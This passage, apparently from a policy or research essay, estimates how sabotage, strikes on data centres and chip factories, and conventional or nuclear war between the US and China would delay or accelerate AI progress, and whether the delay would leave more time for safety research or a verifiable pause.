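Investors' reactions may affect the length of a delay more than bombing does, because private companies pay for nearly all American AI data centers. If a country lost no chips, but investors' fear of further attacks cut its compute growth from 3 times a year to 1.5 times, then after two years it would have 2.25 times its starting compute instead of 9 times. It would be 15 months behind where it would otherwise have been. In the first example, destroying 90% of all existing chips left it one month behind after two years.

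A war would also damage the businesses that pay for AI. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade of Taiwan alone would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. Companies with falling sales would spend less on AI, and governments would have to spend money on weapons and relief. The United States and China would stop most of their trade with each other, including trade in the Chinese electrical equipment that American data centers use.

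Researchers' deaths would slow AI progress most in a nuclear war, because the leading American AI companies are clustered around San Francisco and one weapon could kill a large share of their staff. A conventional war would more often scatter researchers than kill them. American laboratories might dismiss Chinese employees as security risks as both countries' governments took more control of the work. Losing researchers would slow progress less in a later war, once AI did more of the research.

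### How a war could speed AI up

Wars also lead governments to fund work they would otherwise leave to companies. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 already commits substantial resources to more computing power and treats it as a resource for fighting, according to Defense.info. During the Second World War, the United States built an atomic bomb in about three years by giving the work almost unlimited money and priority over other projects, but it did so on territory that no enemy could bomb.

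German aircraft production rose from about 15,000 in 1942 to about 40,000 in 1944 despite heavier Allied bombing, because the government concentrated on fewer types and moved the work to many smaller plants. A fuel shortage eventually grounded the aircraft, after the Allies began attacking oil plants in May 1944. In the strike model, cutting off a scarce input similarly slows AI progress more than destroying finished equipment does. But unlike German aircraft factories, chip factories can't run on ordinary machine tools and hastily trained workers.

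Governments could also speed up AI by dropping safety rules. A company that normally spends three months testing a model before using it for research could skip the tests, and officials could waive the permits that delay power plants. This would save months at most, far less than the delay from losing Taiwan's factories but much more than the delay from a minor act of sabotage. A government that lost a few data centers and responded by funding, protecting and deregulating its best laboratory might reach superintelligence sooner than if nobody had attacked it.

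### Ranges for four kinds of conflict

The table gives a plausible delay for the country that suffers the attack, compared with peacetime.

| Conflict | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | None to about one year | Conjectured, from repair times and the worked example |
| Limited strikes on data centers or chip factories | A few months to five years, and no more than three in the last year of development | Modeled |
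| Long conventional war | One to ten years | Conjectured, with modeled strikes as a guide |
| Nuclear war | A few years after limited use, decades or longer after attacks on many cities | Conjectured |

Sabotage could achieve the most for the effort involved if it ruined a single crucial training run and the victim didn't notice for months. It could also achieve nothing, since the company might restart the run from a saved copy.

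The upper end of the range for a long conventional war assumes that Taiwan's factories are lost, strikes continue and investment collapses, all at the same time. The lower end assumes that both governments protect their best laboratories and treat AI as a weapon they need to win. The strike model's seven-and-a-half-year run falls within this range, but no one has modeled how the effects would combine.

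The range of possible slowdowns from a nuclear war is based on a guess about whether an advanced economy would survive. If both countries used one or two weapons against ships or bases and then stopped, the economic shock might slow AI progress more than the physical damage. If they destroyed each other's largest cities, few people would build data centers, but people in countries that had not been attacked would still know how to train AI.

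These delays are for one country, and the world gains less time if only one country is hit. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and an attack sets it back by two years. China then builds superintelligence first, only about six months later than the United States would have. The delay could be somewhat longer if China had been relying on American ideas. In the model behind *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops.

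### Whether the extra time would make AI safer

Extra time improves safety only if people use it to learn how to control AI. A negotiated pause is designed for this. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines a scenario in which the US and China agree in 2029 to stop frontier development when AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and to restart it in 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count the chips, and both countries continue safety research during the pause.

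A war would delay AI, but governments would also move their projects into guarded sites under military control and would want capabilities they could use to defend themselves. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, there would be "little room for safety research" if leaders came to see AI as decisive during a war, and even less for cooperation.

Suppose superintelligence is two years away in peacetime and a war delays it by another two. If the war also cuts yearly safety research to 40% of its peacetime level, the four years produce only 1.6 peacetime years' worth of research, less than the two years' worth that would have been done without the war. Safety research would have to continue at more than half its peacetime rate for the delay to increase the total. Safety researchers also need chips, and they would be competing with the war effort for a much smaller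 supply.

Delay can be harmful even when researchers use it well, if it brings the two countries level. *Agreements Have a Clock* tests rules that slow the leader late in an intelligence explosion. Some of these rules lower the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one, because the follower can catch up while both have very capable AI. A successful attack on the leader's compute could also let the follower catch up, and the two governments would then be in a closer race with much more reason to hate each other.

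Progress might also jump when a company regained its lost chips. In the slowdown model, a company with a tenth of the compute needs software about 1.7 times as efficient to reach the same capability. If it then regained all its chips, it would at first improve about 1.7 times as fast as a company that had never lost them, because it would have developed better algorithms during the years of shortage. A rival might not know about those algorithms.

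The strongest argument that the time gained by a war would be useful is that it might allow an agreement that was impossible before. Leaders who had just fought over AI would no longer need persuading that it was dangerous, and a loss of compute could make cheating slower at first. *Agreements Have a Clock* calibrates a model in which a follower that secretly resumes work during a pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Chips keep accumulating even when both countries obey the rules, so cheating gets faster the longer a pause lasts. After a war, it would get faster as the two countries rebuilt their compute, and at recent rates of growth they could rebuild well before their governments trusted each other enough to let inspectors in.
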